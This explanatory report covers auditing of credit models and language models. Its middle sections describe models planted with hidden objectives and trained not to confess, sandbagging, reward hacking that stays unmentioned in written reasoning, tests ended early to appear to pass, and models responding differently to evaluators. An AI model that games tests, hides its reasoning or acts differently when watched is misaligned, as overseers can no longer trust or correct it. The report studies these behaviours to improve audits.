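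She could also test the model without explanations, using random pairs of invented applicants who differ only in their postcode. One pair with different decisions proves that the postcode matters. Suppose the decisions differ for a share ε of all possible pairs. The chance that n random pairs all miss this is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn). To get this chance below δ, she needs about (1/ε) ln(1/δ) pairs. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, that is about 100 × 3.0 = 300 pairs. If she finds no difference, the postcode may still matter, but a model in which it changed the decision for 1% of pairs would have had at most a 5% chance of passing.

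If the counterfactuals are honest and the model is linear, she needs one query to find out whether the postcode matters. A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. The boundary between approval and refusal is therefore flat, which means a straight line for two features and a plane for three. The shortest route to a flat boundary meets it at a right angle, and along this route every feature changes in proportion to its weight, so a feature with a weight of zero doesn't change. However many features there are, the postcode matters to the model exactly when it differs between the applicant and her nearest counterfactual.

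Other explanations help less reliably. An anchor is a set of ranges within which the model nearly always makes the same decision, such as "refused whenever income is below €1,500 and time in the job is under a year". In the worst case, a truthful anchor gives the auditor no information that she couldn't infer from the decision alone, because all the points it covers may lie farther from the decision boundary than the applicant does. For a decision tree, which is a branching series of questions, the natural explanation is the path the applicant's answers followed. The auditor checks whether the postcode appears on that path. If it doesn't, she changes another answer to reach a different branch and checks the new path.

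| Method | Type of model | Queries needed in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Random pairs without explanations | any | about (1/ε) ln(1/δ) pairs |
| Nearest counterfactual | linear | 1 |
| Anchors | linear | in proportion to d log(2c/ε), for d features and anchors that each cover a share c of the population |
| Decision paths | decision tree | in proportion to the number of nodes (questions and outcomes) in the tree |

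Typical cases were much better than the worst ones. On a standard dataset about adults' incomes, ordinary anchors more than halved the number of queries needed to learn a linear model. On the same data, detecting that a tree with 1,158 nodes used gender took 10 queries on average, compared with 160 for random testing. For a tree of similar size for credit defaults, it took 54 queries instead of 905.

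These savings depend on the auditor knowing the type of model. Many lenders use models with curved or jagged boundaries. For these models, one nearest counterfactual shows only what matters close to one applicant. The auditor would need counterfactuals for many different people, and she might still miss a region where the postcode affects the decision.

### One counterfactual that reveals the postcode and one that hides it

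A two-feature model is enough to show how the one-query audit works and how a provider can defeat it. Let h(x) = sign(3x₁ + 4x₂ − 10), where x₁ is an income score and x₂ is a postcode score. The bank approves anyone whose total is zero or more. An applicant at (1, 1) gets 3 + 4 − 10 = −3, so the bank refuses her.

Her distance from the boundary is 3 divided by √(3² + 4²), which is 3/5 or 0.6. The shortest route runs in the direction (3/5, 4/5), so it adds 0.36 to her income score and 0.48 to her postcode score. Her nearest counterfactual is therefore (1.36, 1.48), where the total is 4.08 + 5.92 − 10 = 0. From these changes, the auditor can tell that postcode matters and that the weights on income and postcode are in the ratio 3 to 4. A competitor could learn the same from this answer, so even an honest bank has a reason to dislike exact counterfactuals.

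A dishonest bank can answer (2, 1) instead. The total there is 6 + 4 − 10 = 0, so this point is also on the boundary, at a distance of 1. The postcode score is unchanged, so an auditor who trusts the answer will conclude that the model ignores postcodes. The answer is false only in claiming that no closer point exists. If the bank just tells the applicant that a higher income score would have got her the loan, that statement is true. It might even be accepted as the kind of explanation that the Court of Justice suggested could be enough.

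An auditor can catch the lie as long as the bank's decisions are honest. XAudit, by Yadav and colleagues, proposes sampling points closer to the applicant than the supposed counterfactual. If the bank approves any of them, the counterfactual it gave was not the nearest. In this example, about 14% of the circle of radius 1 around the applicant lies on the approval side, so 20 random points would expose the bank about 95% of the time. With 20 features and the same two distances, the share falls to roughly 1 in 800, and the auditor would need about 2,400 points for the same chance of exposing the bank.

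The auditor can get her proof faster by ignoring the explanation and raising only the postcode score, from 1 to 1.75, which flips the decision. Yadav and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about anchors. By their formula, checking an anchor's stated accuracy to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, takes about 18,400 samples, whereas the random test needs 300 pairs to detect an effect on 1% of them. They recommend testing without explanations when the provider is likely to lie.

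### Providers with something to hide

Le Merrer and Trédan call the general difficulty the "bouncer problem". A bouncer turns a man away from a club because of his skin colour but tells him that his shoes are wrong. The man can't disprove this from one refusal, because the club could well have a dress code that he fails. Similarly, a company that explains its decisions over the internet can always find a respectable rule that would have produced the same result for a given customer. To expose the lie, somebody has to find two answers that contradict each other, such as the man's refusal and the admission of another man wearing the same shoes.

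A provider can avoid contradictions by sending the auditor decisions and explanations that all come from a second, harmless model. Yadav and colleagues concede that no number of queries would reveal the substitution. They suggest that the provider could give its model to a trusted third party, who would answer the auditor's queries.

Researchers have described subtler methods that do not change the model's decisions. Aïvodji and colleagues introduced the term "fairwashing" for one of them in 2019. A company with a biased model looks for a simple set of rules that appears fair and reproduces most of the model's decisions, then presents those rules as the explanation. Many sets of rules may agree with the model in, say, 95% of cases, and some will rely on the postcode much less than the model does. Such rules will score well on measures of how closely they match the model, but the few cases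 where they disagree with it may be exactly the ones in which the bias shows.

Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that LIME and SHAP can give misleading explanations of a model even when the company runs both programs correctly. Both methods test the model on invented people, who often look odd, like a 20-year-old with 25 years in the same job. A developer can build a model that detects these inputs and treats them fairly while treating real applicants unfairly. The explanation then describes the fair behaviour. An auditor who distrusts the bank's explanations and runs LIME herself through the bank's website would get the same misleading result. The consumer group that tests a bank with invented profiles runs a similar risk unless its profiles look like real customers.

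Bordt and colleagues argued in 2022 that explanations can be a problem even without fraud. When a bank explains a refusal, the applicant may use the explanation against it in court, so the bank wants one that she can't contest. LIME, SHAP and counterfactuals can give different reasons for the same decision, and each method has settings that change its output. There is no agreed standard for which reason is right, so a bank can try several and send the most convenient without stating anything false. A regulator could narrow the choice by prescribing the method and settings, but would first have to decide which explanation it wants.

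The argument is strongest when the two sides have opposing interests. A bank's engineers who use SHAP to find out why a model makes errors have no reason to deceive themselves, and they can compare several methods. The same explanation is much weaker evidence when the bank uses it to defend itself.

### Why pooled explanations are hard to check

*Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) works out when thousands of customers can pool the decisions and reasons they received to check explanations that none of them could check alone.

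They treat an explanation as two things: a region R around the applicant, and a simple rule g that is supposed to match the model f inside it. An anchor states its region outright, while LIME implies one through its weights. They then define:

- local loss, the share of people inside the region for whom the simple rule and the model disagree, or Pr[g(x′) ≠ f(x′) | x′ in R]
- local mass, the share of the whole population that falls inside the region, or Pr[x′ in R]
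- locality, written λ, the smallest local mass of any explanation that the provider gives

A low local loss is necessary for a trustworthy explanation but doesn't guarantee one. If the region contains only the applicant, the rule "refuse" has a local loss of zero but explains nothing. At the other extreme, a rule that matched the model's decisions for the whole population could replace the model.

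In this analysis, the auditor receives a random sample of people, with the model's decision and the explanation for each. She sets a limit for acceptable local loss and tries to estimate how many explanations exceed it. To judge one person's explanation, she needs other people from the same region. If the region holds one person in a million, a sample of 20,000 will contain nobody else from it about 98% of the time.

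She might still hope to combine weak evidence from many regions. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg proved that this can't rescue her in general. For any method she uses, there are a model and a set of explanations with locality λ that will give her a wrong estimate at least a third of the time, unless her sample is larger than about

c₀ / (ε λ^(1 − c₁ε))

where ε is the larger of her two error tolerances and c₀ and c₁ are fixed constants. When ε is small, the required sample grows almost in proportion to 1/λ. They also give a method whose sample size grows in proportion to 1/λ, so the size of the regions really is what decides whether the audit is feasible.

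The region an explanation covers shrinks quickly as the number of features grows. Suppose a credit model uses 20 unrelated features, and an explanation covers the middle half of the population on each. Only about one person in a million (1 in 2²⁰) is in the middle half on all 20. A provider could widen the region, but then a simple rule may no longer match a complicated model.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct a case with no good compromise between accuracy and coverage. The data lie on three spheres, one inside another, and the model gives the middle sphere a different decision from the other two. For a point on the outer sphere, any linear explanation over a ball-shaped region either is wrong for at least a sixth of the region or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the population, where d is the number of features. With 20 features, this is less than one person in a billion, so even a complete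 record of every adult in the EU would probably contain nobody else from the region.

Real credit data are not arranged in spheres, and the paper does not measure the locality of explanations that lenders send. It accepts that anchors for tables with few features can be both useful and checkable. The analysis does not cover SHAP, because Shapley values come without a region or rule that an auditor could compare with the decisions. The results are worst for images, which have thousands of pixels. An explanation of a decision about an image may fit that picture and practically no other that anyone would take.

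Their conclusion that collectives of users can never audit explanations also depends on the points arriving at random. A consumer group that can submit invented profiles can fill a small region itself instead of waiting for real customers to turn up there. The sampling check exposed the false counterfactual at (2, 1) in this way. But few people can apply for the same loan 2,400 times, so the group needs a provider that answers large numbers of invented applications with the real model, and the model must not detect that they are invented.

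### Access to the model, and proof without access

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg think the only way forward is a third-party auditor with more access to the model, possibly including its training data. An auditor who has the model on her own computer can easily run it on as many points in a region as she likes. In the two-feature example, she would see directly that the postcode has a weight of 4. She can also compute the nearest counterfactual herself, try LIME with several settings to see whether the bank's stated reason still appears, and look for a part of the model that treats invented people differently from real ones.

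EU law already gives some authorities a way to do this. The GDPR empowers data protection authorities to obtain all the information they need for their tasks, and the *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment requires companies to hand over claimed trade secrets to the authority or court. CK could not have compared her score with those of thousands of other people without seeing their data, but an authority could do it for her. The authority would still need a reliable log or a cryptographic proof of which model is running to establish that the model it received was the one that scored her.

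Yadav, Laufer and colleagues designed ExpProof for companies that refuse to show their model to anyone. It lets a bank, for example, prove to a customer that it computed her explanation correctly, without revealing the model's weights. The bank first publishes a commitment, a string of characters computed from the weights. The commitment ties the bank to one version of the model, and nobody can work out the weights from it. The settings for LIME, the explanation method, are either public or fixed in the same way, so the bank can't adjust them for a particular customer.

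When the customer applies, the bank sends her the decision, a LIME explanation and a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical certificate that a statement about secret data is true. Her computer can check the certificate without seeing the data. It covers the steps of LIME in turn:

- The bank didn't choose convenient neighbours. It commits to a secret random number in advance, the customer sends another, and the sum of the two determines which invented people the program uses.
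- The decisions on those people came from the committed model.
- The weights for distance are right. Exponentials are awkward to prove directly, so the proof compares each one with a table of values computed beforehand.
- The linear formula is close to the best possible fit. The bank doesn't have to repeat the fitting inside the proof, because a related calculation gives a lower limit for the error of any formula. If the bank's error is only slightly above that limit, no other formula can be much better.

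The tests used three public datasets on income and credit, with 14 to 23 features and 300 invented neighbours for each explanation. For neural networks with standard LIME, the bank's server took at most about a minute and a half to produce a proof. The proof was about 13 kilobytes, and the customer's check took about 0.12 seconds. These figures seem acceptable for a loan, since the applicant can wait two minutes. But the networks had only two layers of 16 units each, so the tests give little evidence about models with millions or billions of weights.

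Yadav and colleagues also tested a version for refused applicants who are far from the boundary. Everyone near such an applicant is refused too, so ordinary LIME has no approved cases to compare. The modified program first searches outwards for the nearest approved point it can find, then explains the decision there. Its explanations matched the model at least as well as ordinary LIME's, but a proof took almost five minutes.

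ExpProof would stop the bank from making up a reason, using one model for decisions and another for explanations, or running LIME repeatedly until it gives a harmless result. It would not stop a bank that trained the committed model so that LIME's explanations would look harmless. The proof would then be valid but the explanation misleading. To rule this out, the bank would also have to prove how it trained the model. Other researchers have studied such proofs, but ExpProof does not attempt them.

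## What auditors learn from a model's internals and written reasoning

An auditor who obtains the bank's two-feature credit model can read the weight on the postcode directly. A language model has billions of weights, and a single one seldom means anything by itself, so she also needs tools to interpret them. She can also read the reasoning that many language models write before they answer, called a chain of thought. It is much easier to read than weights, but it can leave out what led to the answer.

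### The case against black-box audits

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors need more than black-box access, a position that later experiments have tested. A language model accepts far more inputs than anyone could try, so an auditor with only black-box access has to guess which questions matter. Such testing can reveal failures but can't prove that there are none. A company that knows the questions in advance can also train the model to answer them well without fixing the underlying fault. As far as was publicly known when the paper appeared, outside audits of the leading private models had relied mainly on black-box access.

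An auditor who has the model's weights can search for failures more efficiently. She can use a computer to calculate how small changes to each part of the input would push the model towards a bad output, make the most promising change and repeat. She can also alter the model's internal activity directly, which may expose a fault that only a very rare input would otherwise trigger.

Interpretability tools could provide evidence that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor checking whether a model panders to users' politics. If she can only ask the model questions, she can only look for signs of pandering in its answers. With white-box access, she can train a probe, a simple program that tries to guess from the model's internal activity whether the user has said he is conservative or liberal. If no probe can tell, the model can hardly be adjusting its answers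 to his politics. But a large model almost certainly registers something as obvious as a stated political view, and a probe that detects it does not show that the model acts on it.

Fine-tuning, a short period of extra training, can reveal abilities the model has but does not normally show. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but this often leaves the knowledge in place, and fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples can undo most of the safety training. An auditor who fine-tunes the model learns what someone who stole a copy could make it do.

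Background documents, training data and code help an auditor decide where to look. If a company hired an unrepresentative group of people to rate the model's answers, she has a reason to test for that group's biases. The company's internal test results show her what its staff have already covered. The training data may let her trace a fault to its source, and working code can save her weeks of setting up her own fine-tuning.

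Casper and colleagues concluded that auditors should disclose what access they had and that closer scrutiny requires more access. They based these conclusions on a survey of what each technique can do and did not compare auditors with different access on the same model. They also acknowledged that interpretability methods were imperfect.

### Four teams and a planted objective

Marks and colleagues made such a comparison in 2025, in an experiment led by the AI company Anthropic. They gave a language model the hidden objective of pleasing reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. They first trained it on invented documents about mistakes that reward models supposedly make, such as favouring recipes that contain chocolate, and then rewarded it for exploiting some of these mistakes. The model also began exploiting mistakes it had never been rewarded for exploiting,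 so it had apparently learned a general aim. The researchers also trained it not to reveal this aim.

Four teams who did not know the objective then investigated the model. The three with access to the weights and training data found it, but the fourth, which could only send the model messages, did not. Between them, the successful teams searched the training data, tried to provoke revealing answers and used sparse autoencoders. These programs break a model's internal activity into thousands of separate patterns, many of which match a recognisable topic.

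The result fits Casper's argument well, but only four teams took part, and they may have differed in skill as well as access. The teams with the weights also had the training data, which included documents describing the mistakes the model was exploiting. An objective that arose by accident would leave no such documents, so the experiment can't show how much the internals alone would help an auditor.

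Later in 2025, Taylor and colleagues tested whether auditors could detect sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. One team fine-tuned five models, some of them to sandbag, and a second team could not reliably identify which ones. Black-box methods failed because the sandbagging models imitated weaker ones convincingly. Fine-tuning on a single correct example restored their full performance, which supports Casper's point about hidden abilities. But it sometimes improved the other models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

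People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Bricken and colleagues therefore had AI agents investigate the model that Marks's team had built. An agent working alone found the objective in 13% of attempts, and combining the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42%.

### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used the same approach on a much larger scale in *AuditBench*. They trained copies of a Llama model, whose weights are public, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests or a habit of inventing citations. They planted each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations that displayed it or with invented documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, using a milder method for half of them and a stronger one for the other half.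 This gave 56 models (14 × 2 × 2).

The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could always chat with the target, and in most runs it had one extra tool. Three of the tools change how the target produces text:

- prefilling, in which the agent writes the first words of the target's answer and the target has to continue from there
- user sampling, in which the target writes the user's next message instead of its own
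- text completion, in which the target continues a plain piece of text outside any conversation

Each tool came in a basic version and in one where a helper model wrote varied prompts. The internal tools included sparse autoencoders, steering (adding a fixed pattern, such as one associated with honesty, to the target's internal activity) and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each tool and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

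| Tool added to ordinary chat | Access | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| none | black-box | 35.5% |
| text completion with a helper model | black-box | 58.0% |
| user sampling with a helper model | black-box | 53.2% |
| prefilling with a helper model | black-box | 51.6% |
| any of these three without the helper | black-box | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| records of conversations held by Petri, an automated auditing tool | black-box | 30.9% |
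| honesty steering | white-box | 22.3% |

Internal tools beat plain questioning on the easiest group, the models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the milder training against confession. The five internal tools averaged 46.9% on this group, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. One behaviour in the group was scepticism about proposed AI regulation, which chat alone uncovered in 1 of 16 runs. A sparse autoencoder picked out patterns related to AI governance, which led the agent to ask about specific laws, and the agent succeeded in 8 runs. With an activation oracle, it succeeded in 14. But prefilling and text completion with a helper succeeded in 15 without access to the model's internals.

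The advantage disappeared on harder targets. For models that learned from example conversations, auditors succeeded about 34% of the time with either chat or internal tools under the milder training against confession. Under the stronger training, they did worse with internal tools than with chat by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points, depending on how the behaviour was planted. None of the internal tools helped expose a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treated everyone else normally. User sampling with a helper did help, because the target kept generating users who worked at Anthropic.

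Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools often produced good evidence that the agent failed to use. In two thirds of the runs that offered basic text completion, the agent never tried it. Honesty steering made some models admit to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time following these up. On a model that cheated at programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code, the sparse autoencoder pointed to the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about coding. A better investigator might have learned much more from the same evidence, and far more capable models than Haiku 4.5 are now available.

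Although the three best tools are labelled "black-box", an auditor with a normal account often could not use them, because many companies do not let customers prefill an answer or bypass the chat format. A company could allow this without exposing its weights, and in this test it would have helped the auditor more than the internal tools did. Those tools may perform better or worse elsewhere. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that behaviours that come from narrow training on one topic may be easier to find than faults that develop gradually. Every model tested also had a hidden behaviour, so the success rates do not show how often an auditor would report one in a model that had none.

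An auditor who builds an activation oracle from the model she is auditing may miss that model's fault, so she needs to build it from an earlier version that does not have the fault. MINT Research's newsletter *Alignment and Control* (2026) describes an experiment in which Fornasiere and colleagues made activation oracles from two models, one fixated on Italian food and the other on military submarines. Each oracle detected the other model's fixation but tended to miss its own.

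Internal tools look more promising when the auditor already knows what to look for. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, which is earning a high score through a shortcut that defeats the purpose of the task. Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, built probes that detect this signal as the model works. Such probes are useful for detecting a known fault, but Marks's teams could not have used one to discover their model's objective.

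### Why written reasoning can reveal intentions

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains why a model might write down a plan that its makers would object to. Nearly all leading language models were transformers, which compute each word in a fixed number of layers. Information moves from the early layers to the later ones and can return to the early layers only through the text written so far. A long calculation in which each step depends on the one before therefore has to pass through the text, much as a person needs paper for long division. Models may also tend to write out their reasoning even when they don't need to.

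Companies usually reward a reasoning model for its final answer and not for how its reasoning looks, so the reasoning can contain things that training has taught the model to keep out of its answers. Korbak and colleagues cite models that wrote "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage" before doing so. In a 2025 OpenAI experiment described in Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026), a monitor that saw only a model's actions caught 60% of the cases in which the model ended tests early to make its work appear to pass. A monitor that also read the reasoning caught 95%.

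A model's written reasoning can also omit what determined its answer. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) reports that when Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its answer to match a hint inserted in the question, its reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. In the other cases, an auditor reading the reasoning would have had no sign that the hint decided the answer. So although reasoning that mentions a plan to cheat is good evidence of the plan, the lack of any mention is only weak evidence that the model had no such plan.

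*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) separates three ways in which monitoring can fail: the text omits the information, nobody can understand the text, or the monitor misses something plainly stated. A better monitor fixes only the third. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes an easy-to-run test for the other two, in which any capable language model rates the text for legibility (whether a reader can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains the reasoning needed to reach the answer). An outside auditor could run this test, but only with access to the full reasoning. Some companies show only a summary, and an auditor can't tell from a clear summary whether the original was legible.

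In *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch*, Brodsky (2026) reports research suggesting that monitoring a model's written reasoning can fail when that reasoning is the main clue to a problem. An auditor who also has a log of the model's actions can check the reasoning against it and might find, for example, a payment that the reasoning never mentions.

Korbak and colleagues warned that models' written reasoning might not remain a useful source of evidence. Longer training on final answers could make the text drift from ordinary language. Training that rewards tidy or inoffensive reasoning could teach models to leave out important parts. New designs could let models do more of their reasoning internally. According to a TechCrunch article quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026), OpenAI planned in September 2026 to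 use "recurrent depth" in its Astra model. This technique generally passes information through the same layers several times before the model writes a word, so longer calculations can stay out of the text.

Developers may be able to slow the loss of monitorability. *Monitorability Is Trainable* reports that training models specifically for monitorability made their reasoning easier to monitor, even in models whose reasoning had become hard to monitor. The paper leaves open how well the improvement lasts under further training or when a model tries to evade the monitor.

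Korbak and colleagues considered whether companies should show a model's written reasoning to users, who could then report problems, but made no recommendation either way. A company whose customers read all of the reasoning would be under pressure to train it to look safe, which could destroy its value as evidence. Letting an auditor read it in confidence creates less of this pressure, though a company that expects the auditor's findings to embarrass it might still be tempted to train the reasoning this way.

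### A penalty that reached the reasoning by accident

Google saw the effect of such training in one of its runs. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) disclosed that a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Words related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but the model kept taking shortcuts. The share of shortcuts that its reasoning failed to mention rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

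Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes more of the safety report that Google published with the model. The training run was small and did not contribute to any model that Google released. During training, features of the model's solutions that are associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. If these features track the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts the model took at the start, it took about 126 by the end, and the number it did not mention in its reasoning rose from about 11 to 46. An auditor who only counted suspicious words in the reasoning would have reported a large improvement.

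In a comparable Google run, the reasoning was hidden from the process that assigned the penalty. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop. Google cited this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. According to Naru News, OpenAI had seen a similar result in 2025. When researchers penalised a model for reasoning about cheating, it cheated less but did not stop, and it no longer mentioned cheating in its reasoning.

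A training setting can cause the same harm even if it doesn't look like a penalty on honesty. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reproduces an earlier Anthropic experiment with open models. Some runs included a KL penalty, a common setting that discourages a model from drifting too far from the text it would have produced before training. Models trained this way learned to cheat while their reasoning described an honest attempt to solve the problem. One possible reason is that the original model rarely wrote about cheating, so the penalty discouraged mentioning it more than doing it.

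An auditor needs to know how a company trained its model to judge how strongly innocent-looking reasoning suggests good behavior. Two models may produce equally innocent text, one because it seldom cheats and the other because its training punished it for mentioning cheating. The auditor needs to ask whether any reward or penalty depended on the reasoning, whether the people or programs that graded the model could see it, and whether the company kept earlier versions of the model for comparison. She should also ask whether staff read the reasoning to find and fix weak spots in the training tasks. Korbak and colleagues warn that when a company repeats this process over many training runs, the models it keeps may be the ones that cheat without mentioning it.

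Training history affects a model's behaviour as well as its reasoning. In August 2026, Anthropic revised its account of why Claude models had been involved in security breaches. According to MINT Research's *Agents and AI Security* (2026), Anthropic trained a model on 80 tasks that allowed cheating and concluded that extensive experience with such tasks can teach a model to carry out long sequences of harmful actions. An outsider who examined only the finished model would have struggled to find this cause.

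Even with full training records, it is hard to tell which part of training produced a given trait. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a method for measuring how strongly different training pressures make a trait more or less common. If the method works on the largest models, an auditor could use it to check a company's explanation of where a fault came from.

### Models that respond to who is asking

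A model may also give an auditor different answers from those it gives other people. *User awareness in frontier models*, published by the research organisation Transluce in August 2026, examines what happens when a model can tell who its user is. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave Claude models 280 user identities through Claude Code, a programming tool that includes the user's email address in the text the model receives. There were 70 each of well-known people in AI, invented people at the same organisations, celebrities from other fields, and ordinary members of the public. The tasks were unrelated to the user's identity and included grading answers, handling borderline requests, and predicting how confidently the model would stick to a decision.

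The average effects were small. With well-known AI figures, Claude was 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it said, and gave slightly lower grades. Some individuals had much larger effects. Claude was 7.3 points less likely to treat a borderline request as suspicious when it appeared to come from Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, and 14 points more likely when it appeared to come from Emily Bender, a linguist known for criticising claims about AI. Well-known AI safety researchers, the kind of people who audit models, made up 23 of the 280 identities but eight of the ten with the largest overall effects.

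In the main Claude runs, the reasoning seldom revealed the effect. It mentioned the user's identity in under 1% of trials, although the researchers could see only summaries of these models' reasoning. They then compared 24 models from six families, using Askell's name and a few controls. Of these, 22 reported lower confidence when given Askell's name, and the drop was statistically significant for 16. Older models often mentioned the user, as GLM-4.6 did in 64% of its reasoning. The latest GPT and Claude models did so in less than 3% but still changed their answers. Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception among recent models and mentioned the user in 63%.

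Zhong and colleagues did not find the changes obviously harmful in the cases they tested. They worry more that a model could one day underperform for evaluators or manipulate powerful people. An auditor can reduce the problem by repeating her tests under several identities, including those of ordinary customers. She can't rely on a fixed list of names, because their effects differ between models. When the researchers repeated the full test on another model, GLM-5.2, Askell fell to 45th place and other safety researchers had the largest effects.

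The study also shows what black-box access can achieve. The researchers changed one detail and compared the answers, as the consumer group did with the bank's postcodes, and found an effect they would probably have missed by reading the reasoning alone. A probe might have shown that a model recognised Askell, but the researchers would still have had to compare answers to show that this made a difference.

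### What outside auditors give back

A blind test of a model requires outsiders, because the people who trained it know what they put in. When a company plants a fault in a model and lets outsiders look for it, the company learns whether its auditing methods work, and everyone learns how much to trust an audit that finds nothing.

Suppose a new model has a 10% chance of containing a serious hidden fault, and the audit never raises a false alarm. If the auditor's methods find 58% of planted faults, the best rate in AuditBench, a clean audit lowers the chance to 0.1 × 0.42 / (0.1 × 0.42 + 0.9), or about 4.5%. On the hardest models in AuditBench, the average success rate was 22.2%. At that rate, a clean audit would lower the chance only to about 8%. Without blind tests, nobody could tell which of these detection rates an audit had. Even blind tests may overstate the rate, because faults that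 arise naturally may be harder to find than planted ones.

Outsiders can also question how a company interprets its results. Anthropic described Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its "most aligned" model by its own measures. Fortune (2025) reports that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator that tested the model, could not rule out that the model's low rates of deception were partly due to its awareness of being tested. Anthropic acknowledges that models can recognise tests and may behave differently in them. Both organisations could accept the same test scores and still disagree about how the model would behave with customers.

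Such disagreements matter because companies now use these results to argue that their models are safe. Anthropic (2025) based its argument that a model lacked consistent dangerous goals partly on an alignment audit, trials on models with planted faults, and evidence from its training methods. An outsider can examine each step of such an argument, but needs much the same material as the company's own researchers had. An embedded evaluator may be able to get that material, but an auditor who receives only the finished model and a summary of its reasoning has to accept the company's word on how the model was trained.

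## Human override, shutdown and withdrawal from use

An audit that finds a fault in a model protects people only once someone acts on the finding. A loan officer can override a single credit score, the bank can stop the whole scoring system, and the provider can withdraw the model from every customer or roll it back to an earlier version. The loan officer usually has no authority to stop the system, and stopping it at one bank doesn't affect other banks that use the same model.

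The technical specification ISO/IEC TS 8200, *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), sets two conditions for controllability. The system must show its state to the person in charge clearly enough for that person to control it, and it must accept and carry out instructions that change its state. According to the specification, controllability is a technical prerequisite of human oversight and can be important for systems that nobody can fully explain. Following the specification is voluntary and does not by itself give a system the legal presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

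### Overriding a single decision

The provider must design a high-risk system so that people chosen by the deployer can override its output. *Article 14* of the current law, which the European Commission publishes online, also requires oversight measures to match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

To use an override well, a loan officer needs information that the model lacks. For example, the model may classify an applicant as new to her job because her employer changed its name. The officer can catch this error and override the score, but only if she has time to read the file and the bank doesn't penalise her for disagreeing with the score.

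An auditor can quickly check the override mechanism by overriding a score in a test copy of the system and seeing whether the final decision changes. To find out whether officers use it well, she can plant errors among the decisions they review. Suppose she gives them 2,000 old applications with the model's decisions, 100 of which she knows to be wrong. The officers correct 60 of the wrong decisions but also overturn 190 of the 1,900 right ones. They leave 40 errors in place and add 190, for a total of 230, compared with 100 for the model alone.

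Overrides reduce the number of errors only if

e × c > (1 − e) × f

where e is the share of the model's decisions that are wrong, c is the share of wrong decisions that people correct, and f is the share of right decisions that they overturn. In the example, e is 0.05 and c is 0.6, so the officers would have to overturn fewer than about 3.2% of the right decisions to do any good. They overturned 10%. The formula counts all errors equally, although a wrongly refused loan and a wrongly granted one harm different people.

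The number of overrides therefore tells an auditor little by itself, since officers who often override the model may be making the decisions worse.

For remote biometric identification, Article 14 forbids deployers from acting on a match unless two competent people have separately confirmed it. If each person misses 30% of false matches and their errors are independent, both will miss only 9%, but the figure could be close to 30% if they trust the machine for the same reasons. The EU or a member state can waive the double check by law in policing, migration, border control and asylum where it considers the requirement disproportionate.

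### Whether human overseers make a system safer

Many lawmakers have assumed that human oversight of algorithms works. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 laws, bills and other policy documents from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by machines, 14 stressed that officials must keep their discretion, and seven required "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely.

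Green then reviewed research on how people work with algorithms and concluded that people can't reliably provide the protection these policies promise. People sometimes trust bad advice, as when London police officers using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. They sometimes also override advice in harmful ways. Judges in several parts of the United States often detained defendants whom a risk-assessment program recommended releasing, and they often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Green did find some contrary evidence. Staff who screened reports of child neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their program's errors.

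One reason for the poor results is that agencies usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to catch its mistakes. Judging whether a prediction is good can be harder than making one. According to research that Green cites, training people and telling them to check the output does not eliminate automation bias. Article 14 requires providers to enable overseers to stay aware of this bias, but the deployer decides how many cases an officer must handle in an hour. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, call this division of responsibility asymmetric.

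Courts have also accepted human discretion as a safeguard without evidence that it works. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, as long as they used their own discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that a score is useless if it can't change any sentence, and that a court worried about the program's errors should have examined the program more closely.

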